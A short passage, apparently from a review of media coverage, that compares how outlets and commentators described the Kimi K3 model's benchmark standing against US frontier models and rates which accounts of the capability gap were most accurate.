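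Moonshot's own summary came close to this on the first day, although it left out hacking. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* and Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* also came close. The first placed K3 just behind Sol and Fable 5 on many benchmarks, and the second gave a similar ranking and made clear that it came from Moonshot's figures. Clark added a warning about brittleness. Before the government results came out, scaling01 and thezvi gave the most useful estimates of the gap, at four to six months. Axios' first report was also reasonable, but its second was the least accurate of these accounts because it treated a win in web design and a good rank in chat as the end of America's lead.
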